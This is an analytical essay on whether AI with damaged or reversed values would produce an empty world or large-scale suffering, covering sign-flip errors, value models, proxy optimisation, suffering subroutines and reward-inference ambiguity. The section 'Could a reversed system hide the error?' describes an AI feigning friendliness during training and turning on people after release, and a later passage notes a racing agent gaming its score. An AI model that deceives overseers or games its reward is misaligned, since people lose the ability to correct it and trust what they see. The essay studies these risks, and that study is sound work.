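One participant considered an AI that starts with no knowledge of the world and learns from the reverse of the objective its makers intended. This participant put the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed a problem at under one in a million, and didn't go lower partly out of caution about stating very small probabilities. The other participant first estimated about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered the estimate to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the arguments about early detection.

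The first number is the chance that a sign error, once it has happened, leads to extinction. The second appears to cover the whole catastrophe, including whether the error happens at all. If sign errors of this kind affected one important project in 100, the first estimate would imply an overall risk below one in 100 million, so the disagreement is larger than it looks. Both participants gave personal judgements and did not derive their numbers from data on software errors.

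A third participant also estimated about one in a million, because the error had already happened once at a major company with an important system. This person thought greater care in future might reduce the probability by only a factor of ten or so. But one sign error is weak evidence about the later steps, in which a system has to become dangerous and escape notice. The participant who gave the lowest estimate also expected sign errors to happen again, but without much effect on the world.

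### Would anyone notice in time?

The main argument for a very low estimate is that people would notice the error early. A network that learns from scratch on a reversed objective will most likely fail to learn anything useful. The participant with the lowest estimate had made this mistake many times and seen that result. If the system did learn to do something harmful, people would switch it off. Dach adds that the GPT-2 error became clear very early in training.

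But people can catch an obvious error only if they look, and at OpenAI nobody who could stop the run was looking. Other participants pointed out that computing time is expensive, which gives companies a reason to keep training through the night. They also recalled that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed only about two hours of training. How far people can rely on early detection therefore depends on how fast a system becomes dangerous compared with how often they check it. The interview summary *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports that Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected gradual progress and thought researchers would correct problems as they came up. Someone who expects sudden jumps in ability has less reason to rely on researchers correcting problems in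 this way.

A reversal is one of the easiest errors to test for. A system with a reversed goal gets every simple comparison wrong, such as whether it is better to cure a patient or to torture one, while a system with one damaged content bit might get nearly all of them right. In the 101-bit example with the faulty rewrite, if testing catches 999 in 1,000 reversals but only half of the content errors, about 1 in 100,000 of the systems that pass will have a reversed goal and about 1 in 20 will have damaged content.

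This benefit depends on the tests being independent of the bug. If a test reads its scores from the same code that contains the sign error, a reversed system can get full marks. If this happens in one reversal out of 100, the share of reversed systems among those that pass rises tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000, even though the tests are no less sensitive. A person who reads the system's output avoids this problem because they don't rely on that code.

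### A goal added to a capable system

The lowest estimate applies only to a system that learns from scratch. The same participant thought a sign error more plausible in an AI that already understood the world and then received its goal as code, which it followed literally. Such an AI could become dangerous without a long period of clumsy misbehaviour first. The participant seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way. If someone did, the main worry would be that nobody could write the goal correctly, and a sign error would be one example of this.

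Suppose, in the example, that human values are so hard to specify that each of the 100 content bits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is then only about 6 in 1,000. With a 1 per cent chance of a wrong sign, the probability of a pure reversal drops to about 1 in 17,000. The chance of heaven also drops, to about 6 in 1,000, so heaven remains 99 times as likely as hell. If every content error leads to an empty world, difficulty in specifying V makes an accidental hell less likely only by making an empty world almost certain.

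Today's language models fall between the two cases. Developers first train them on a lot of text and then apply rewards for good behaviour, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2. By the time a reversed reward could affect such a model, the model would already have most of its abilities, so the argument that it would fail to learn no longer holds. GPT-2 did learn, but its goal was not a separate piece of code that it read literally. The reward changed its behaviour gradually, so anyone who sampled its text during training could have seen the change.

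### Could a reversed system hide the error?

Anirandis also suggested to Rohin Shah that an AI with a reversed goal might pretend to be friendly during training and turn on people after they released it. Shah thought this implausible, because the skills needed for deception take time to train, and the error would be visible before then. He would expect the problem if developers built the AI's capabilities in one module and then added its goal in another, but he doubted that they would build advanced AI this way.

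Shah's argument about timing is weaker for a model that has learned a lot from text before it receives any reward. But deception faces a second obstacle, because a reversed reward reinforces output that people would rate badly. A system that behaved well to avoid notice would lose reward, and training would push it back towards open misbehaviour. Concealment is easier if the reversal comes late, when little or no training remains to discourage it.

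Anirandis later came to think that developers would probably catch a sign error before release, and worried more about one that occurred afterwards. Tests before release can't catch an error caused a year later by a cosmic ray, a faulty update or a changed database setting. Small risks also add up over time. If each update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a reversal that nobody catches, a system that receives 1,000 updates has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one such reversal.

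The effect of such an update depends on the system's design. A model whose parameters no longer change has no sign bit for a programmer to flip, and a reversed reward has no effect on it unless training resumes. A system that keeps learning from a live score, or that looks up an explicit goal each time it acts, is vulnerable for as long as it runs. Design rules that make a sign flip harmless, like those Yudkowsky proposes, would protect such systems even when nobody notices the flip.

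## Do most errors in good values lead to emptiness or to suffering?

A sign flip is only one way to damage a goal. An AI's version of V might omit one of the things people value, give it the wrong weight, confuse it with something similar, or reverse it while keeping everything else. These partial errors far outnumber complete reversals of V, so they largely determine whether hell is a common or rare result of misaligned AI.

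### What an optimiser would build with a damaged goal

The best-known argument for emptiness comes from Yudkowsky. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that doesn't value novelty replays one experience forever, as in *Complexity of value*. A mind that wants pleasant feelings, whether or not they are about anything real, feels forever that it has just made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A mind that doesn't value subjective experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

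He calls futures like these dull and pointless. He thinks some omissions would do little harm, but any one of several others would remove almost everything of worth, because valuable things appear only if something that values them creates them. The same reasoning applies to torment. A universe of minds in agony is also a very particular arrangement of matter, and an AI with no reason to build one wouldn't create it by accident while making paperclips.

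All three of his examples remove something good, but human values also include dislikes, and an AI could lack one of those instead. Suppose it has every human value except the view that suffering is bad. It would fill the universe with people, friendship, art and discovery, but it would never prevent pain for its own sake. It would cause pain wherever that made a story better or a discovery faster. How bad this world would be depends on how often pain helps get the other things people want.

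A wrong weight can have a similar effect. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives an example from Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it more important to avoid the "lascivious" dreams it might cause than to avoid the pain. An AI that learned its values from the historical record, and gave too much weight to norms like this one, could permit suffering that hardly anyone would now defend. An AI that instead gave suffering far more weight than its makers intended might conclude that the best universe has no minds in it.

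An AI can also have the right values but apply them to a distorted concept. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a scenario called MisconfiguredMinds, in which people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries to do this, but its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it creates are a bit abnormal and might suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects the density of suffering to be vastly lower than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. But the AI still follows the instruction about quantity, so it makes as many of these minds as it can.

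If the error reverses one value and leaves the others intact, the result depends on which value is reversed. An AI with a reversed taste for novelty would seek monotony, which is close to Yudkowsky's first example. An AI with a reversed attitude to pain would cause as much pain as its other goals allowed.

### A model with 100 values

A simple model shows how often random errors of these kinds would add up to something like a reversal. Each world in the model is a list of 100 numbers, one for each thing people care about. A positive number means the world contains the thing, a negative number means it contains the opposite, and zero means neither. Resources are limited, so the squares of the numbers can add up to at most 1, and more of one thing means less of another.

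Human values are a list of 100 weights, v, whose squares also add up to 1. The score of a world x is v·x, found by multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding the results. The best world is x = v, which scores 1. The worst is x = −v, which scores −1, and the empty world scores 0.

The AI learns an imperfect version of the weights, u = v + noise, where the noise in each of the 100 weights is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/10. The length of the noise vector is about σ. The AI picks the world that scores highest under u, which is u rescaled to length 1. That world's score under human values is the cosine of the angle between u and v.

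Only one of the 100 directions in which noise can push runs along v, so nearly all the noise is at right angles to it. The learned goal therefore extends about 1 unit along v and about σ units sideways, and by Pythagoras's theorem

true score ≈ 1/√(1 + σ²)

If σ = 1, the noise is as large as the values themselves, but the AI still achieves about 0.71 of the best possible score. For the score to be negative, the noise along v would have to fall below −1. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so the chance of that is about 1 in 10²³.

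If σ = 10, the typical score falls to 0.10. The noise along v now has a standard deviation of 1 and makes the score negative in 16 per cent of cases, but the average score in those cases is only about −0.05. The AI spends almost all its resources on combinations of things that have no net effect on V, and does a little good or a little harm with the rest.

As σ grows further, u becomes a random direction. Half of all random directions have a negative score, but in 100 dimensions hardly any are close to −v. The table gives the chance that a random direction scores below −0.5, which is halfway to the worst possible world.

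| Number of dimensions | Chance of a score below −0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | about 1 in 20 million |

In one dimension there are only two ways to use all the resources, the best world and the worst, so any error that changes the outcome reverses it completely. Noise of σ = 1 then leads to the worst world 16 per cent of the time. With σ = 10 in 100 dimensions, the noise along v is equally large, so the AI's movement along v is reversed just as often, but nearly all of its movement is usually perpendicular to v.

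The same model also applies to single errors. Suppose all 100 values have the same weight and the error is the only noise.

| Error in the learned goal | True score of the world the AI picks |
|---|---|
| One value missing | 0.995 |
| One value given double weight | 0.995 |
| One value reversed | 0.98 |
| Ten values reversed | 0.80 |
| Fifty values reversed | 0 |
| All values reversed | −1 |

With unequal weights, reversing a single value of weight w gives a score of 1 − 2w², which is negative only if w is above 0.71. If someone gives avoiding suffering that much weight, reversing this one value would make the world worse than an empty one.

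These results favour emptiness, but they assume, among other things, that the noise in each direction is independent. A line of code that multiplies the whole list by −1 violates this assumption, as does any error that pushes many values the same way. If a real system's errors all lie along a few directions, including v, the rows for one to three dimensions are more relevant than the row for 100. This would apply to a language model that represented good and bad behaviour along a single direction.

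In the model, producing the opposite of a good thing also takes exactly as many resources as producing the good thing. And the model's scale makes it easy to overlook how much suffering a small negative score can represent. A score of −0.05 is a twentieth of the way to the worst universe anyone could build. If the AI controls many galaxies, that could mean far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

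### Values that multiply

The most doubtful assumption is that the score is a sum. In the model, losing one of 100 equal values lowers the score by half a per cent, whereas Yudkowsky thinks losing a crucial one would destroy nearly all the value. Both can be correct about different kinds of value. If goods add up, the other 99 still count when one is missing, but if they multiply, a single zero makes the whole product zero. A universe of art, discovery and friendship with nobody conscious in it seems worthless, which is the result we get if we multiply its other goods by the amount of consciousness.

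Multiplication makes values fragile in the other direction too. Suppose that the value of a world is

N × w

where N is the number of minds and w is the average quality of their lives, positive if the lives are worth living and negative if they aren't. An error that leads the AI to build no minds sets N to zero, and the world is empty whatever the AI believes about quality. An error that leaves N at its maximum and moves w from 1 to −0.1 produces a world a tenth as bad as the intended one was good. MisconfiguredMinds is an error of this second sort, and only one factor has to go wrong for it to happen.

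The size of N depends on what the AI counts as a mind. Tomasik roughly calculates that an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed to simulate one human, since a cow has 3 billion neurons and a human has 85 billion. Many people who care about animals think a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person. If they persuaded the AI's makers of this but the AI misunderstood what makes a cow happy, the result would be worse by their own values than if they had failed to persuade the makers.

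Most random changes to a detailed description of a happy mind would presumably produce something that isn't a mind at all, just as most large random changes to a bread recipe don't produce another kind of bread. But an AI that understands minds well might make an error at a higher level, replacing "a happy mind" with "a mind that reports being happy". An error like that can leave everything needed for consciousness in place.

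### Where a proxy leads

Errors in real systems often come from optimising a proxy, something that usually goes along with what people want and is easier to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a proxy that omits some of what people want. In their model, a world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute k has a lower limit, bₖ. The attributes draw on shared resources, so reducing one allows more of another. A robot receives a goal that includes only some of the attributes.

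They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lower limit. Otherwise, the robot could get a higher score by reducing a missing attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase something included in the goal, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If the system maximises a proxy, revenue plus engagement, it might first pass through a state with 5 units of everything, for a total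 of 20, the highest possible. It would end with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report this pattern for their example, with optimisation of the proxy helping at first and then doing harm.

Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, the robot eventually drives true utility below any given level, however low. Consider the highest score the robot could get by its own goal while keeping true utility at or above that level. It could score higher still by further reducing an attribute missing from its goal. Every state with a higher score has true utility below the level, so the robot eventually ends up in one of those states. The first condition is that people can't keep utility up by letting one attribute rise forever while another sinks forever. The second is that the missing attribute's lower limit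 is low enough.

That last condition matters most for whether errors lead to emptiness or to suffering, because the theorem takes the limit, bₖ, as an input. The mathematics is the same whether bₖ stands for the absence of something good or for extreme suffering. In the website example, the missing attributes stop at zero because an amount below zero would use up resources just as an amount above zero does.

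The limit for a mind depends on what the optimiser can save by treating it worse. An AI that has no use for people saves resources by not feeding them. They might suffer before they die, but keeping them alive in agony would use more resources than letting them die, so the limit is absence. An AI that does have a use for people saves resources by lowering their welfare to the worst level at which they still do the job, which can be far below zero.

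Factory farming already works like this. Farmers want to produce meat cheaply, and the price mostly doesn't reflect the animals' welfare. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them kept in conditions that maximise production at the animals' expense. They also cite the argument that people who permit this are "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper, equally indifferent people would stop farming animals. Neglecting animal welfare would then result in no farmed animals rather than suffering ones, because the cheapest technology had changed, even though people's values hadn't.

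A proxy can also cover everything but measure it badly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is an action's true value and X is an error. They study the method OpenAI used on GPT-2, which penalizes straying from the original model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

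The result depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the original system makes an error larger than t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. Now suppose it behaves exactly as before, except that one output in 10,000 has an error of about a million. This adds about 100 to its average reward. The penalty, measured as a KL divergence, is only about 0.002, because the original system already had about a one in a trillion chance of an error that large. With a light tail, where the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), that chance would be far smaller and the same change would have a penalty of about 100.

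With heavy-tailed errors, a system can get an enormous reward while 9,999 of its 10,000 outputs are only as good as they were before training. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can then grow without limit while the average true value stays no higher than the original system's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

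They found similar results for a simpler kind of optimisation, in which the system picks at random among all actions whose proxy score is above some threshold. When the errors are heavy-tailed enough, a very high score almost always results from one huge error. The score then provides no information about V, and the expected true value goes back to the average over all actions.

They also examined two reward models. They had one score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot, and the scores were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. A search for texts with extreme scores found none useful to a cheating system. Using the best text it found 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point, at a penalty of more than 13. The results for random strings were less clear. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but future reward models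 may be different, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of V.

The floor here is the original behaviour, which is neither heaven nor hell. For an AI choosing at random among arrangements of matter, it would be an empty world. An independent error can waste all the optimisation effort but can't turn it against V, because an extreme error is as likely to come with a good outcome as with a bad one. The outcome can fall below the floor only if large errors tend to occur where true value is low. Competition for resources can cause this, as in the website example, and the outcome then again depends on whether the things that lose out disappear or suffer.

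In an early case of a bad proxy, a program that learned to play a racing game got a high score without finishing the course. This is a small-scale example of emptiness, because the flawed goal led the program to stop racing, whereas a reversed goal might have led it to drive backwards.

### Suffering as a by-product

The argument for emptiness assumes that an AI with no interest in minds won't create any. Sotala and Gloor give two reasons to doubt this.

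One way an indifferent AI could cause suffering is by creating workers. It might need robots or programs to carry out parts of its plan, and it would have to make them act in the right way. Animals feel pain because it guides their behaviour, and the fact that pain evolved suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. An indifferent AI would use pain if it were the most efficient option. Sotala and Gloor call the sufferers "suffering subroutines", a term they take from Tomasik.

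These workers might have no pleasures to compensate. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage open-ended behaviour such as play, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers and supplied whatever they needed for their tasks would have much less use for positive emotions than for negative ones.

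The other reason is that the AI may run simulations. To predict how people behave, it might simulate them in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious, put them in many situations and delete them afterwards. To estimate how common other civilisations are, it might re-run the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls harm to simulated minds "mind crime".

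Neither possibility requires an AI with values close to human ones. The paperclip maximiser could do both, and even an AI with a recognisable moral theory might. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that wants as much happiness as possible and accepts an estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that space colonisation is delayed. That AI might well use robots that suffer if they were ready sooner than robots that don't.

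Suffering could be vast even if it took up very little of the AI's resources. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If an AI used one billionth of one star's capacity to run suffering minds, there would be 10¹⁶ of them, more than a million times the number of people alive today. On the scale of the 100-value model this would round to zero, but it would still count as hell unless something good made up for it.

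But it isn't clear that a very capable AI would find pain useful. Evolution had to work with nerve cells and small changes to existing animals, while an engineer designing a mind from scratch has more options. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea that minds could be motivated by differences between more and less pleasant states, without any suffering. Ordinary software guides its behavior with numbers, and hardly anyone thinks it feels pain. An AI could also predict people's behavior with statistical models too coarse to be conscious, much as forecasters predict the weather without simulating every molecule of air.

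The likelihood of these by-products depends on what suffering requires. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that doesn't try to avoid causing suffering will almost certainly run many of them. If suffering requires something as specific as a certain kind of self-model, the AI would build one only if it had a reason to. Nobody knows which is right, and the answer could determine whether the paperclip universe counts as empty or hellish.

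For this reason Tomasik doubts that near misses are clearly worse than complete misses. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough human values to avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, such as being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have nothing to stop it from simulating animals in unbearable pain if that helped with some calculation. A near miss might also misunderstand consciousness and so create fewer conscious minds than an AI with the right values would.

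### How many things have to go wrong?

Another argument against emptiness is that a good world needs many things to go right, while a single serious defect can ruin it. A person with food, friends and interesting work can still be miserable because of chronic pain. Sotala and Gloor call this the Anna Karenina principle, and also cite research showing that bad events affect people more strongly and for longer than good ones. They are discussing how a civilisation driven by competition could drift into large amounts of suffering, but both points apply equally to an AI with slightly wrong values.

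The principle shows that failure is easy, but it doesn't show that failure causes suffering. In animal domestication, one of the original examples, a species has to meet a long list of conditions, and most fail at least one. Those that fail usually stay wild rather than become unhappy farm animals. Similarly, an error in an AI's values makes lives miserable only if it allows those lives to exist.

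In a second small model, an AI creates minds only if it gets 20 features of human values right, and those minds have good lives only if the AI also gets another 30 right. It gets each feature right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each feature right | Good lives | Minds with something wrong | No minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 99% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
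| 97% | 22% | 33% | 46% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 12% | 88% |
| 80% | under 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

The middle column shows the dangerous outcome. Its probability is small for a very accurate AI, peaks at about a third when the AI gets each feature right 97 per cent of the time, and falls again for an inaccurate AI, which rarely creates minds. Tomasik predicts a curve of this shape. He compares it to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of zero or 100 per cent and the most somewhere in between. On his account, the risk of a near miss would be roughly zero with no research on giving AI human values, higher with some research, and zero with perfect research. He doesn't claim to know which side of the peak we are on.

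The numbers 20 and 30 are invented, and the middle column overstates the danger, since many minds with something wrong would still have lives worth living. Changing the numbers moves the peak. If 45 of the 50 features were necessary for any minds to exist, and only 5 for their lives to go well, the middle column would never rise above 4 per cent. The model also leaves out workers and simulations, which could add suffering to the last column. Still, it explains why someone can believe that most possible errors lead to emptiness and also worry about an AI whose makers have very nearly succeeded. The 100-value model doesn't have this peak, because a small error there always leaves most of the good intact.

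### Estimates

In an online discussion in 2022, people who think about AI risk gave probabilities for what would happen if a superintelligent AI didn't share human values and took control of the future. Some were highly confident that the result would be a universe with little or no consciousness in it. One participant was surprised by this and gave the following numbers:

- 60 per cent for a mediocre or worthless world without consciousness
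- 10 per cent for a mediocre world with consciousness
- 30 per cent for a "weak dystopia", which is worse than nothing but not close to the worst possible world.

Before allowing for other people's views, this participant would have considered the worthless world and the weak dystopia about equally likely. The participant assigned no probability to a "strong dystopia", the category that would include SignFlip. So even the more pessimistic side of this exchange expected bad worlds to come from something other than a clean reversal.

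The participant's reason was that developers train AI on goals that have a lot to do with people, such as predicting what they will say. Nobody really wants a goal like that, but an AI that pursued it to the extreme might fill the universe with something resembling people, and nobody would have checked that their lives were good. This is the same outcome as in MisconfiguredMinds, but it comes about in a more realistic way.

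Another participant replied that many arrangements of matter bear some relation to what an AI learns by predicting humans, and far more of them are unconscious than conscious. A working conscious mind is complicated, so the AI's goal would have to contain a lot of correct detail to require one. This person added that a paperclip maximiser would also be excellent at predicting people if it had the information, so predicting people well doesn't mean having a goal that involves them.

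The reply is strong if the AI looks for whatever satisfies its goal with the fewest resources, because the imitation of a person that needs the fewest resources is unlikely to be conscious. The reply is weaker if it rests on counting possible arrangements, because training needn't pick evenly among them, and an AI that has read most of what people have written already has a detailed concept of a person to build its goal around. All the percentages are personal guesses, offered as such. The main disagreement behind them is whether a goal that is wrong about people would still be about people.

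## Can a system that learns values from people mistake them for their opposite?

Nobody knows how to write V down in full, so many researchers hope that AI can learn it from people's behavior. The equal-length argument is strongest here, because a person who wants something and acts sensibly to get it behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite but always picks the actions least likely to achieve it. The two explanations have almost the same description length.

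### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from how they act. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person in terms of three things:

- a policy, π, which gives the action the person takes in each situation
- a reward function, R, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it
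- a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, and which contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

An observer sees only the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation and would learn nothing by watching for longer.

Even then, many pairs fit. The one that matters most for heaven and hell uses the negated planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite:

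(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If we give the negated planner the negated reward, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose a woman with a headache can take a painkiller or leave it. Under R, taking it scores 1 and leaving it scores −1. The planner p picks the action with the higher score, so −p picks the action with the lower score.

| Planner | Reward function | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|
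| p | R (she wants relief) | Takes it |
| p | −R (she wants the headache) | Leaves it |
| −p | R (she wants relief) | Leaves it |
| −p | −R (she wants the headache) | Takes it |

If she takes the painkiller, two explanations remain. Either she wants relief (R) and acts sensibly, or she wants the headache (−R) and always picks the action she likes least. An AI that adopted R as its goal would try to cure her headaches, while one that adopted −R would try to give her more.

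Occasional mistakes don't help distinguish the two pairs. If p picks the better action nine times in ten, −p picks the worse one nine times in ten, and both pairs predict that she takes the painkiller 90 per cent of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case in which neither explanation makes the person irrational. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She calls, so the players compare cards. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and have concluded from his confident play that he will. For this hand, the reward functions in the two explanations are exact opposites.

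Most people could find out which by watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we interpret other people using many assumptions about how they think, and an AI may not share them. The AI could examine the procedure in Alice's brain instead, but it would have to know what each part of that procedure stood for.

### Why simplicity doesn't separate them

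When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. An AI could apply it by giving each pair a starting probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the pair's description length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two negations, so in any programming language that can express them briefly,

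|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

for some small c. If c is 3 bits, one pair starts out at most eight times as likely as the other. Both pairs give the same probability to everything the person does, so under Bayes' rule those odds never change, however long the AI watches. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no real difference, since two negations take almost no time.

Premise 2 of the equal-length argument is therefore roughly true of this learner, because it sets probabilities by description length. To see how such an AI might act, suppose it gives R a probability of q and −R a probability of 1 − q, and maximises the expected score:

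qR − (1 − q)R = (2q − 1)R

If q is exactly 0.5, every world has an expected score of zero and the AI has no preference between heaven and hell. If q is 0.51, it pursues R, and if q is 0.49, it pursues −R. In either case, unless it can gather more evidence, it makes the same choices as if it were certain. A small quirk of the programming language could move q from one side of 0.5 to the other, and so determine whether the AI pursues the best world or the worst.

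But there are other candidates besides R and −R. Armstrong and Mindermann build three of them directly from the policy. The first is the empty reward, which scores every action zero, so people want nothing and follow their policy anyway. The second gives a person 1 point for doing whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else. The third is the negation of the second.

| What people want, according to the pair | What an optimiser for that reward would do |
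|---|---|
| What we would ordinarily say they want (R) | Build a flourishing world |
| The opposite (−R) | Build a hell |
| Nothing (the empty reward) | Nothing in particular, since every outcome scores the same |
| To do exactly what they already do | Keep people acting as they do now, mistakes included |
| To do anything except what they do | Stop people from acting on their choices |

The three pairs built from the policy are each at most a constant longer than the shortest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair is longer, because it has to specify every human bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include the size of that difference. Judgements about what counts as a bias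 also differ between cultures, and even one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions.

They offer this part only as a conjecture. If it is right, and the reasonable pair is 100 bits longer than the empty pair, the empty pair is about 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as either R or −R under a simplicity prior. An AI that adopted the most likely explanation would pursue neither heaven nor hell. The empty reward would not affect an AI that averaged over all the explanations, because it adds nothing to any score, but the other two rewards built from the policy would probably outweigh R and −R.

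### Objections to the result

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2018 published its reviewers' comments on an earlier draft. One reviewer complained that the paper had no experiments with people. Another pointed out that the constants could be large, in which case "among the simplest" would mean little, and asked for an upper limit on them. This worry applies mainly to the pairs built from the policy, because for R and −R the constant only has to cover two negations.

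Critics have also objected that the same argument would defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative, adjust their equations to match, and make the same predictions, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the original paper, answers that physicists can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, but two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can lead to vastly different worlds if an AI maximises them. This is a good answer for R and −R, because the sign determines which outcomes the AI pursues.

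The critics have a better case against the conjecture. If the brain actually uses something like the reasonable pair, that pair may be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, even if it is very complicated. Or the brain may contain nothing that divides neatly into a planner and a reward. Neither possibility would help an observer tell (p, R) from (−p, −R).

### Assumptions that break the tie

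People constantly judge each other's wishes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they get its opposite is enough to settle the sign. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of this should give R odds of 99 to 1 over −R. The observed person's behaviour can't change those odds, so all the confidence comes from the assumption.

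Current methods build it in. The usual model of an imperfect decision-maker, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to

e^(βR)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. Reversing the signs of both β and R leaves the formula unchanged, so it contains the same ambiguity as the planner and reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines β as zero or more, and this restriction settles the sign. With a negative β, a person would be more likely to choose an option the less they wanted it.

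In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how wrong the Boltzmann model can be before it misleads a learner. They prove that the learner still identifies the best actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if the person departs from the formula in other ways. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error. The learner must also have the right model of what each action leads to and of how much the person discounts the future.

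A learner with a positive β assumes that people tend to choose what they value in every situation. Most people take painkillers for headaches, and the learner would correctly conclude that they want relief. But a gambling addict may usually place another bet while wishing to stop, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the addict wants to bet. This kind of assumption makes a complete reversal of someone's values very unlikely, but it can cause partial ones.

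Tasks with known goals can also settle the sign. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores a method that observes people on tasks where the learner already knows what they want, estimates how well they plan, and applies that estimate to other tasks. If we know that the woman wants relief and she takes the painkiller, her planner is p and not −p. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues go further and train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards. The network came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour. Their guarantee holds only if people behave in new cases as they did in the examples, so it would give little protection if the network learned from people choosing groceries and then had to interpret how they vote.

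### What recent work can identify

Much of the recent theory is about what remains uncertain in models that already fix the sign of the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers one standard model, in which even unlimited data leave a "shaping" term in the reward uncertain. Shaping adds bonuses and penalties that depend on the situation and cancel out over time, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best in that environment and can't turn a reward into its opposite.

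The ambiguity is more serious if the environment changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the logarithm of the probability of each action, used as a reward, always fits observed behaviour perfectly. This reward closely resembles the reward for doing whatever one does, and it can give wrong predictions in a new environment. Experiments that change people's circumstances can therefore help reduce the ambiguity. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) also recommends them, because a biased user in one environment can look the same as an unbiased user in a rescaled one. But no such experiment can separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), because both predict the same behaviour in every environment.

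In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, assuming only that a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, an observer can then do nearly as well as the person by supposing that they want whatever they did last. The observer can't in general work out how much they want it. The assumption about losses allows any number of early mistakes, but it excludes someone who gets everything backwards, because their average loss would never shrink towards zero.

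### When the labels are wrong

Developers of language models mostly rely on raters' choices, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and not on everyday behaviour. Each choice between two answers becomes a label. Suppose people truly prefer one answer at a rate p (p is now a rate and not a planner), and a random share ε of the labels are the wrong way round. The preferred answer then wins if people choose it and the label is right, or if they reject it and the label is wrong:

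observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

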